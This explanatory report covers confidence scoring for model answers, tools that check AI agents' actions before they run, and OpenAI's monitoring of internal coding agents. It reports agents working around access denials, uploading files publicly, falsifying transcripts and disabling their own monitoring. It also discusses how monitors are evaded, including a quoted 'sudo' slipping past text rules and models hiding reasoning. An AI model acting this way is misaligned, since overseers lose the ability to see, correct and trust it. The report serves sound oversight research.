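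The score that takes the least compute is stated confidence, which a model gives as a number or a category when asked how sure it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered, swapped and blocked parts of a model's internal activity to find out where this rating comes from. They found that the model forms an estimate of its confidence while producing the answer, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. The stored estimate also accounts for much of the variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's individual words do not explain.

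A model's stated confidence can be useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether or not they were right. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single wording, so a good result may not hold with a different prompt.

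Software can estimate confidence by putting the same query to the model several times and measuring how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. But a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a perfect score. The extra answers also take time and money, and comparing free-text answers may require another model. *Trust in One Round* (2026) calls such methods unsuitable for real-time use and proposes measuring how stable the model's internal states are during a single answer.

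The third signal comes from a probe, a small model trained to predict from those internal states whether an answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers in one layer of the model, w and b are weights learned from questions with known answers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If w · h + b comes to 1.4, the probe's estimate is 0.80. The study also tried more complicated probes, but the linear ones worked best. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an online interface generally lacks.

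Probes often do better than stated confidence, but not always. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where the small models' stated confidence barely beat chance. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on three models and found that probes were generally best on two, while stated confidence was best on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model. That comparison first adjusted stated confidence to match accuracy on training questions, which helped it somewhat.

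*When Words Fall Short* (2026) supports combining a model's stated confidence with a probe of its internal states, because those states contain information about confidence that is hard to put into words. Its method alternates between training the model's written reasoning about its confidence and training an estimator that reads the internal states. This beat the alternatives on familiar kinds of question and did at least about as well on unfamiliar ones. The study also found that an estimator can overfit, improving on its training data while getting worse on new questions, so comparing stated confidence with a badly trained probe can make stated confidence look better than it is.

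### How often leading models guess

The best-known models can also abstain by answering that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another AI model grades the answers.

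The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate effectively measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

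A guess rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives one of the lowest rates, 8%, to a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B. Coverage and error rate are more informative. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so both can be estimated for four models. The table treats partly correct answers as abstentions.

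| Model and effort setting | Correct, of all questions | Guess rate | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |

Fable has the highest net score, 67, because it answers the most questions correctly, even though it gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining on more than half of the rest. But in the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer did five times as much harm as a right one did good, Fable's score would fall to about 19, against 35 for Carbon and 38 for Argon. A law firm could reasonably choose a different model from a quiz website, because wrong answers may do it more harm.

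Hallucination rates also depend heavily on how hallucination is defined and which questions are used. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same afternoon. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) also explains that in October it removed the easiest questions and those it had made public, so rates from before and after that change are not strictly comparable.

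### What a score for one prediction can justify

The table gives error rates over thousands of questions, so a lawyer who asks Fable about one statute cannot use it to tell whether that answer is among the 13%. A score for the individual answer could help, if someone has tested it on similar questions. Likewise, the laboratory could send the blood sample that scored 0.5 to a technician and report the one that scored 3, if past samples show that this rule catches enough of the mistakes.

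Neither score would be enough to judge the classifier. The trust score measures agreement with the training labels, which can be wrong. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, so a prediction that closely matched those codes could have scored well even if doctors would have disagreed with the diagnosis. The score also relies on old examples, so it may stay high after the relation between test results and illness changes.

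A system may lack the authority to act on a prediction even when confidence in that prediction is high. In the shop, a classifier might correctly identify the returned item as a kettle with a trust score of 3, but the agent would still need a supervisor's approval to refund $400.

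## Checking an agent's actions before they run

The shop could enforce its approval rule with software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs. If the agent proposed a $400 refund and the approval field was empty, the software would block the call. Developers base such checks on written rules, records of an agent's normal behaviour and the judgement of a second AI model.

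### One command's route through AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source program that gives one of four verdicts on each proposed action. ALLOW and WARN let the action run, BLOCK stops it, and REVIEW refers it to a person or a second set of rules.

Suppose an agent that maintains the shop's website proposes this shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system:

`"su"do systemctl restart nginx`

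The command uses `sudo` to restart the web server with administrator rights. The quotation marks don't change how the shell runs the command, but they would cause a rule that searches for the text "sudo" to miss it.

AgentTrust therefore starts with normalisation. It rewrites the text in up to nine ways to expose disguised commands, without running any of them. In this example, it joins the pieces of the command and adds the plain version to the original. The later stages check every version and keep the most severe result, so a rewrite can't hide a risk found in the original.

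AgentTrust then checks the action against 42 text patterns that mark risky features and 170 policy rules, each with its own risk level and verdict. For example, one rule gives any use of `sudo` a medium risk level and the verdict WARN. If nothing matches, the verdict is ALLOW unless the operator has changed that default. AgentTrust also suggests a safer alternative for some risky commands, but the suggestion never changes the verdict.

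The program then compares the session so far with seven known attack sequences. In one of them, an attacker explores the system, changes permissions and then runs something with administrator rights. If the agent had already taken the first two steps, the restart would complete the sequence and AgentTrust would raise the restart's risk level to critical.

Without such an alert, AgentTrust treats a lone WARN as ambiguous and can send the command to a language model if the operator has switched on this option. The model rates data exposure, system impact, risk to credentials, whether the action exceeds the task, and how easily someone could undo it. AgentTrust keeps the more severe of the two verdicts, so if the model returns ALLOW, the WARN stands and the server restarts. If the model returns BLOCK, AgentTrust stops the command.

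The final report lists the rules that matched and gives a confidence figure. The figure is one of a few constants, such as 0.95 when both a pattern and a rule matched, so 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of such verdicts are right.

Yang tested AgentTrust on two sets of single actions, one of 300 and one of 630. In the table, an action counts as stopped if the verdict was BLOCK or REVIEW. The share of harmless actions flagged also includes warnings, so the share that AgentTrust would have held up may be lower.

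| Configuration | Test set | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 300 | 94.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| Rules and judge | 300 | 99.2% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |
| Rules only | 630 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 2.0 ms |
| Rules and judge | 630 | 99.7% | 4.8% | 8.6 ms |

The last delay is short because the rules alone blocked more than half of the 630 actions. Actions that went to the judge took about 1.6 seconds on average. In these tests the judge assessed every action the rules had not blocked, a broader set than in the routine described above. When Yang limited the judge to WARN and REVIEW cases in a pilot, this kept about 80% of the reduction in missed attacks, with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

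The rules use no tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for language model use. Yang estimated by simulation that the judge would use about 750,000 tokens in a 50-step session if the whole history were resent at each step, and about 96,000 if mostly the new text were sent.

Yang wrote the rules, the scenarios and the correct answers. When the second set exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario, so the rules would probably score below 93.6% on new commands. Without the normaliser, the share of missed attacks in the larger set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. The check of session history accounted for most of the two-millisecond delay but had no effect on accuracy, because each scenario was a single action with no history.

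### A cheap gate before an expensive audit

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid the expense of having a model examine every action. It consists of an isolated log, a gate and an audit model.

The log is outside the agent's environment. The agent's software can add events to it, but the agent can't read or change what is already there. The log contains the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the data it exchanged with outside resources. This isolation prevents the agent from erasing the record of an action, though the agent could still write misleading reasoning. The study assumes that the log is secure and does not test this assumption.

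The gate is deterministic, so the same events always produce the same result. Some rules depend only on the pending action, such as whether it is a shell command containing certain words. Others also require an earlier event, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context before it tries to send something out. If no rule matches, the action runs without an audit.

If a rule matches, the action waits while the audit model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examines the recent records, the task and the matching rules. It returns "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". After one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, the system blocks the pending action and shuts the agent down.

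A language model wrote the gate's rules. It began with a single rule, to audit every action that changes something or sends information out, and revised the rules and the audit prompt over five rounds by studying the mistakes. The team kept a revision only if it raised

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, C is the number of tokens per run, and C₀ is that number for the first version. On the tuning runs, J rose from 0.325 to 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3, or 0.829.

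The main test used 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of office tasks. Of these, 81 were harmful and 68 harmless.

| Actions the audit model examined | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Those chosen by the untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Those chosen by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

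The tuned gate saved 69% of the tokens and halved the false alarms, but it missed ten harmful runs that the full audit caught. In five of those runs, the gate let the decisive action through. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the benchmark recorded only by element number, so no rule could have identified what the agent was clicking. In the other five runs, the audit model examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

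The team also counted it as an alarm when the model provider's safety filter refused to process a trace, which happened in 14 of the 59 harmful runs that the gated system flagged. If they had ignored these refusals, the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6% instead of 72.8%. The false positive rate is uncertain too, since it was 24.2% on a separate validation set.

Because these runs were recordings, the test didn't block anything, and Zhang and colleagues give no figure for delay. Flagging a run also may not prevent the harm, since an agent that the system shuts down at the third "suspicious" verdict has already carried out the first two suspicious actions. In two simulated attacks on groups of agents, the gated audit caught all 20 attack runs at the harmful step and flagged none of 20 harmless runs, using over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. The harmless runs did not include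 legitimate sensitive operations, which would have been a harder test.

### What rules, baselines and judgement each miss

AgentTrust and the gated audit both combine written rules with a model's judgement of meaning. A third method, anomaly detection, needs a baseline learned from the agent's past runs. The refund agent could do something wrong that only one of the three would catch.

Suppose the agent refunds $260 for a broken coffee machine without a supervisor's approval. A written rule catches this. The baseline may not, because supervisors used to approve such refunds by telephone, so hundreds of past runs have an empty approval field. The customer is honest and the amount is correct, so a model judging the conversation would have no basis for flagging the refund unless it had been given the $200 limit.

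Suppose the agent looks up 300 customers' addresses in an hour when it normally looks up 20. No rule limits lookups, and each one looks reasonable to a model that examines single calls. The number is recognizable as unusual only when compared with the agent's baseline.

A $120 refund for a $12 mug is harmful but statistically normal. It is below the approval limit, refunds of that size are common, and the agent made its calls in the usual sequence. A model that compares the refund with the purchase can spot the mistake. The shop could also write a rule against such refunds, but someone would have to think of the mistake first.

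Rare actions can also be harmless. If a manufacturer recalls a toaster and the agent refunds 300 of them in a day, a baseline will flag the surge even though every refund is correct.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) shows that attacks can be hard to detect without the text of an agent's tool calls. Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled sessions, some of which contained manipulated calls. Given only the tools' names, the length of the responses and a numerical code for the inputs, the classifier had an AUC of 0.64. With the text of the inputs and responses it reached 0.92, and the best method reached 0.975. Most of the attacks changed the content of the calls but not their pattern. The classifier caught 21 of the 57 attacks that altered only the inputs.

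All the attacks in Zavrak's main dataset targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the classifier may have detected attacks partly by recognising that model's style. He also found that the version without text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. A buyer of such a monitor should ask how the seller divided the data between training and testing.

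### How a baseline works

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from sequences of tool calls. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent looks up a patient's symptom keywords, analyses the description and then calls the tools of one or more departments. TraceAegis learns this order from normal runs. It also learns that the agent may call orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, so it puts the departments on the same level.

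It then splits each run into short units, such as "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics", and a language model summarises when each unit occurs. Orthopaedics, for instance, might follow knee pain or arm pain.

A new run has to pass two checks. The structural check flags steps in an unfamiliar order, such as a department call before the keyword lookup. The semantic check flags a run whose order is normal but whose content doesn't fit, such as one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. This check is partly a judgement of meaning, though it relies on conditions learned from past runs.

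For the clinic, Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, TraceAegis caught 97% of the abnormal traces, and 93% of the traces it flagged were abnormal. These figures are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces in which it wrongly flagged about 23 of the normal ones. If only 1% of the clinic's runs were abnormal, the same error rates would mean that only about 11% of flagged runs were abnormal. In a trial at a technology company, staff attacked one of their own agents, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences.

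A simpler baseline ignores order and compares frequencies. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose comparing an agent's last 200 tool calls with a reference period, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where p is a tool's share of recent calls and q its share in the reference period.

Suppose the refund agent's calls used to be 60% order lookups, 20% policy checks, 15% refunds and 5% emails. In the last 200 calls, lookups have fallen to 50% and emails have risen to 15%. The lookups contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6), or −0.132, and the emails 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.05), or 0.238. The other tools' shares haven't changed, so they contribute nothing, and D is 0.106 bits.

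To set the threshold, software draws 5,000 random sets of 200 calls from the reference shares and finds the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. In this example the threshold is about 0.05 bits, and the observed value is higher, so the monitor raises an alarm. This threshold follows from a chosen false-alarm rate, unlike the customary cut-off of 0.2 for the population stability index. The simulation treats calls as independent, but an agent's calls come in sequences, so the real false-alarm rate may differ. Marín and Chaudhary leave empirical tests to later work.

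One wrong refund in 200 calls changes the shares by half a percentage point, which is too little to notice. The divergence is evidence about all 200 calls together, but the proposed system blocks individual actions while the divergence is above the threshold. It could therefore stop a harmless lookup because of the emails that came before it.

### How a baseline ages

A baseline describes one combination of model, prompt and tools. If the shop switches to a newer model that checks the returns policy twice before each refund, the share of policy checks rises and the alarm may go off, even though the agent has become more careful. A rewritten prompt can have the same effect. A new tool also makes the formula divide by zero, because the tool had no uses in the reference period. Marín and Chaudhary avoid this by adding small artificial counts to the reference, but the tool's first uses will still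 look very unusual.

Changes in the software around the agent can also mislead a monitor. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a tool that detects changes in an agent's persona. The tool treated automatic system notices as if the user had written them, and technical words in the notices set off false alerts. The developers estimate that filtering out the notices removed 80% of false alerts in their own sessions.

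An old baseline can also be too permissive. TraceAegis adds relations between tools as it observes more runs, but new runs never remove old relations. If the shop stops having the agent pay before it checks the order, that sequence will still count as normal until someone rebuilds the baseline. Rebuilding it from recent runs is also risky, because any bad behaviour that nobody noticed in those runs will then count as normal.

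Marín and Chaudhary's system can tighten its own thresholds, but only a person can loosen them. This makes it harder for an attacker to loosen the thresholds gradually. After a harmless model update, though, false blocks would continue until someone intervened.

### Blocking or reviewing later

Blocking is useful because some actions can't be undone. The shop may recover an excess refund, but it can't recall an email full of customers' addresses. However, a monitor that has to clear actions before they run can slow or stop everything the agent does.

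The speed of a check depends mostly on whether it uses a language model. According to Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, an outside monitor can check every tool call. The monitor receives the recent conversation, earlier tool results and the proposed inputs, and has 1,000 milliseconds to reply. AgentTrust's rules would easily meet that limit. With the judge switched on, its median delay on the 300 actions was 1,461 milliseconds, so at least half of its verdicts would have arrived too late.

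If the monitor doesn't respond, Copilot Studio runs the tool by default, though administrators can choose to block it instead. With that default, the agent would keep working without protection during an outage. AgentTrust returns REVIEW if its judge fails, which is safer but requires a person to be available. A shop that blocked every action during an outage could not pay refunds or look up orders until the monitor came back. That delay may be acceptable for large refunds but too disruptive for order lookups.

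Wrongful blocks add up over a long task. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that checks actions in place of the user. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If such errors were independent, a task with 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block.

The second of the system's two stages reduced false alarms, but it evidently cancelled some correct alarms too. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, while the full system missed 17% of those actions. These miss rates are imprecise because 52 cases is a small sample.

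Asking a person to approve every action isn't a safe alternative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, a similar feature of its coding agent Codex, cut the number of stops for human approval by a factor of about 200. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of the actions it examines, but that rate alone can't show whether nearly all of them are harmless or the reviewer is lenient.

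When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent often finds a safer way to do the task. But it could also keep trying until it gets around the reviewer, so OpenAI stops the run after repeated blocks.

Review outside the action path avoids delaying the agent and makes a false alarm less disruptive. OpenAI uses it when security software reports that Codex did something unusual on a computer. An AI system examines the original request, the tool calls and the approvals, and its analysis helps the security team tell a harmless mistake from a real threat. A later reviewer can also use the whole session, including events after the suspicious action, and Zavrak designed his classifier for this kind of work. Reviewing whole transcripts can still use many tokens, but the result isn't needed within a second.

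The two approaches suit different actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. For the refund agent, the shop could block unapproved refunds above $200 with a rule that runs in two milliseconds, and check the number of address lookups every night. The nightly check would come too late for the first customers whose addresses leaked, so the shop might also set a fixed hourly limit on lookups.

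## How OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents

OpenAI reviews the runs of its employees' coding agents after they end. It published a description of this monitoring system in March 2026. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that these agents are a sensitive case because they can access some of the company's systems, inspect the code and documentation behind its safeguards, and in some cases try to change those safeguards.

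### From a finished run to a human reviewer

The monitor is a language model. In March it was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It receives the full record of a run, which includes the employee's messages, the developer's instructions, the agent's replies, and every tool call and result. It also receives the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the employee wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.

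Within 30 minutes of the end of a run, the monitor gives any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level, and alerts the teams that investigate. OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the moderate alerts. Human reviewers see only the runs that look problematic, which OpenAI argues limits how much of other people's work they have to read.

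Half an hour is quick for a review of a whole run, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take a second. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and may eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

A language model suits this job because it can compare an action, such as deleting a folder, with what the employee asked for 200 steps earlier. People could do this too, but there are too many runs for them to review. If OpenAI's agents completed 20 million runs in five months and each took a person ten minutes to review, the company would need nearly 4,000 full-time reviewers.

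How well a model reviews an agent's work depends partly on the agent. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, gave agents a side task to carry out alongside an ordinary one, then asked another model to flag the agents that were pursuing a side task. Detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models, according to METR's February *Progress Report* (2026). A company that upgrades its agents but keeps its old monitor may therefore catch less than before.

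This is a good reason to use the strongest available model as the monitor, but that model may also be the one doing the coding. If it started to scheme, it might not report itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between the monitor and the monitored model as one way monitoring can fail. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system has acknowledged the concern and said that the company uses several monitors, including older models, on every run.

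### What the monitor flagged

By March, the system had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. No real run triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 runs triggered a moderate alert, and many of those were tests in which OpenAI's staff tried to provoke bad behaviour.

If the total was 20 million, one run in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. This isn't the agents' rate of misbehavior, because it includes the tests and perhaps some false alarms, and leaves out anything the monitor missed or rated as less serious.

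In most of the incidents OpenAI describes, an agent was too persistent. In one run, an agent got the message "Access is denied", tried several ways around the restriction, and then switched to an approach that complied with it. The developer's instructions had encouraged this persistence, so OpenAI rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Other agents tried to upload files to the public internet.

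In one strange case, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually began replying with its own instructions, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI considered this extreme confusion more than a serious attempt to manipulate whoever was asking. Some readers disagreed and thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. The agent's motive can only be inferred from what it wrote. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no agents with motives beyond their original task, and that finding depends on many such inferences.

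In March, the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million runs, that could still be up to 20,000. These runs are also not a random sample, since an engineer who builds a custom setup may be doing unusual work.

### Why the employee reports don't give the miss rate

According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and found others that people might have overlooked. This is encouraging, since a good monitor should at least catch the cases employees notice. But we can't infer from this what share of all the misbehaviour the monitor caught.

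Suppose the agents misbehaved in 200 runs and employees reported only the 20 most conspicuous. If the monitor caught those 20 and 60 others, it would have caught every case employees reported but only 80 of the 200, or 40%.

The lack of alerts at the highest level has the same weakness. If two runs had involved real scheming and the monitor had a 50% chance of catching each, there would be a 25% chance of no alert.

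OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in ordinary use. It reports a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but says this test is easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

### How to estimate what a monitor misses

One way to estimate how often a monitor catches bad runs is for testers to create some, mix them with ordinary runs and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180 out of 200 bad runs, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a range of roughly 85% to 93% because of the sample size. Even a perfect score on 200 bad runs would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%.

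OpenAI's deliberate tests could serve this purpose, as long as the company also counts the tests that raised no alert. But testers can only plant misbehaviour they have thought of. A monitor may catch 90% of the planted cases but a much smaller share of the real ones, particularly if its developers used cases like the planted ones to improve it.

In random human review, people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag and use the number of bad ones to estimate how many it missed overall. This method doesn't depend on the testers' imagination, but bad runs are rare, so the sample has to be very large.

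Suppose the monitor has caught 500 bad runs, 20 million runs remain unflagged, and reviewers read 3,000 of these without finding a bad one. They can then be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged runs are bad (roughly three divided by the sample size), which is 20,000 runs. The monitor could therefore have caught anywhere from 2.4% of all bad runs (500 out of 20,500) to 100%. To show with the same confidence that it caught at least half, reviewers would have to read about 120,000 unflagged runs and find no bad ones. At ten minutes per run, this would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work.

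If the monitor also gives each run a suspicion score, reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the runs that came close to an alert. If they read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged runs and find 20 bad ones, about 200 of the 10,000 are probably bad. They would still need to sample the remaining unflagged runs, because the monitor may have given the most worrying failures a low score. Random review also conflicts with OpenAI's aim of showing people only the problematic runs, so the company would have to decide how much employee privacy to give up for the estimate.

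A second monitor offers a cheaper estimate. Biologists use the same calculation to count fish in a lake, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the first monitor finds n₁ bad runs, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same runs, then

total bad runs ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

People must first confirm the alerts, since false alarms would distort the result. Suppose the first monitor finds 90 confirmed cases and the second finds 60, with 45 in common. The estimated total is 90 × 60 ÷ 45, or 120.

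| | Second monitor flags | Second monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor flags | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| First monitor misses | 15 | 15 (estimated) | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The first monitor would have caught 75% of the cases. But the formula assumes that when one monitor misses a run, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too. Two language models reading the same transcripts probably share some blind spots. If there were another 80 bad runs that neither model could recognise, the true total would be 200 and the first monitor would have caught only 45% of them, but the formula would still give 75%.

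The employees' reports are in effect a second monitor, but they fall far short of this assumption because people and models are both more likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported, so the formula would put the share of misbehaviour it catches at 100%, even though both may have missed less conspicuous cases.

OpenAI already applies several monitors to every run, so it should have most of the data for this calculation. It could use planted cases to test the assumption that the monitors miss cases independently. If two monitors each miss 10% of the planted cases independently, both will miss about 1%. If both miss the same 8%, the second monitor helps very little, and an estimate based on their overlap will be too optimistic.

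### METR's collection of incidents

Evidence from several companies gives some idea of whether transcripts contain what a monitor would need. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

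It rates each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs in any of the 44 cases. METR therefore concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the companies had applied it.

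That conclusion is about the evidence in the records. A monitor can have the evidence and still misjudge it, as Zhang and colleagues' audit model did in five harmful runs.

METR's collection also has a selection problem because it relies mostly on public reporting. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or disclose. An agent that erased its tracks would be the least likely to appear in the collection, so it is not very surprising that none of the listed agents did.

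Later incidents have weakened the finding. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, found that agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring during two internal coding tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not rate these incidents among its most severe.

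METR's statement is still true of the 44 incidents, but companies can't rely on it for newer agents. Besides running the monitor, they now have to protect both it and the transcript. They can keep the log where the agent can't change it, as Zhang and colleagues propose, and raise an alarm whenever a monitor stops receiving data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

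### Why the monitor needs the agent's written reasoning

OpenAI's monitor would probably catch much less if it received only the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and final outputs alone. Opening a configuration file may be innocent, but the agent's written reason for opening it can reveal a problem before the agent acts.

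METR's June *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment inside Anthropic in which a METR researcher spent several weeks playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. An AI agent that has to plan in writing leaves such notes in every run, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

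This protection lasts only while models need to write down their reasoning and can't easily control what it reveals. In March 2026, the evidence on control was fairly reassuring, as OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when asked to. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but the ability declined quickly with longer thinking and with more training after the initial stage.

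By November the outlook was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can improve this control, as can training on text produced by other models. This is hard to reconcile with the March result, because reinforcement learning is usually a large part of that later training. The effect may depend on what the training rewards.

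The ability to do without written reasoning grows as models get better at predicting text, which is what developers try to achieve in the first stage of training. Perplexity measures this skill:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every such word a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after the first stage are better at reasoning without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence of the same correlation. If it holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the same progress that makes a model more useful also makes its written reasoning less necessary.

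Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect. Draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes each word. In September, safety researchers said the model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model is less monitorable. It describes monitoring as a source of visibility and an additional layer of protection, and treats the model's own alignment as the main safeguard in wide public use. METR had based its more optimistic conclusion on models from early 2026, which could not complete long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

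The UK AI Security Institute has found a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a training run penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. A company that counted only the admitted shortcuts would wrongly conclude that the model had become much more honest.

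OpenAI has accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading because it expects that too much would make the models' reasoning less informative.

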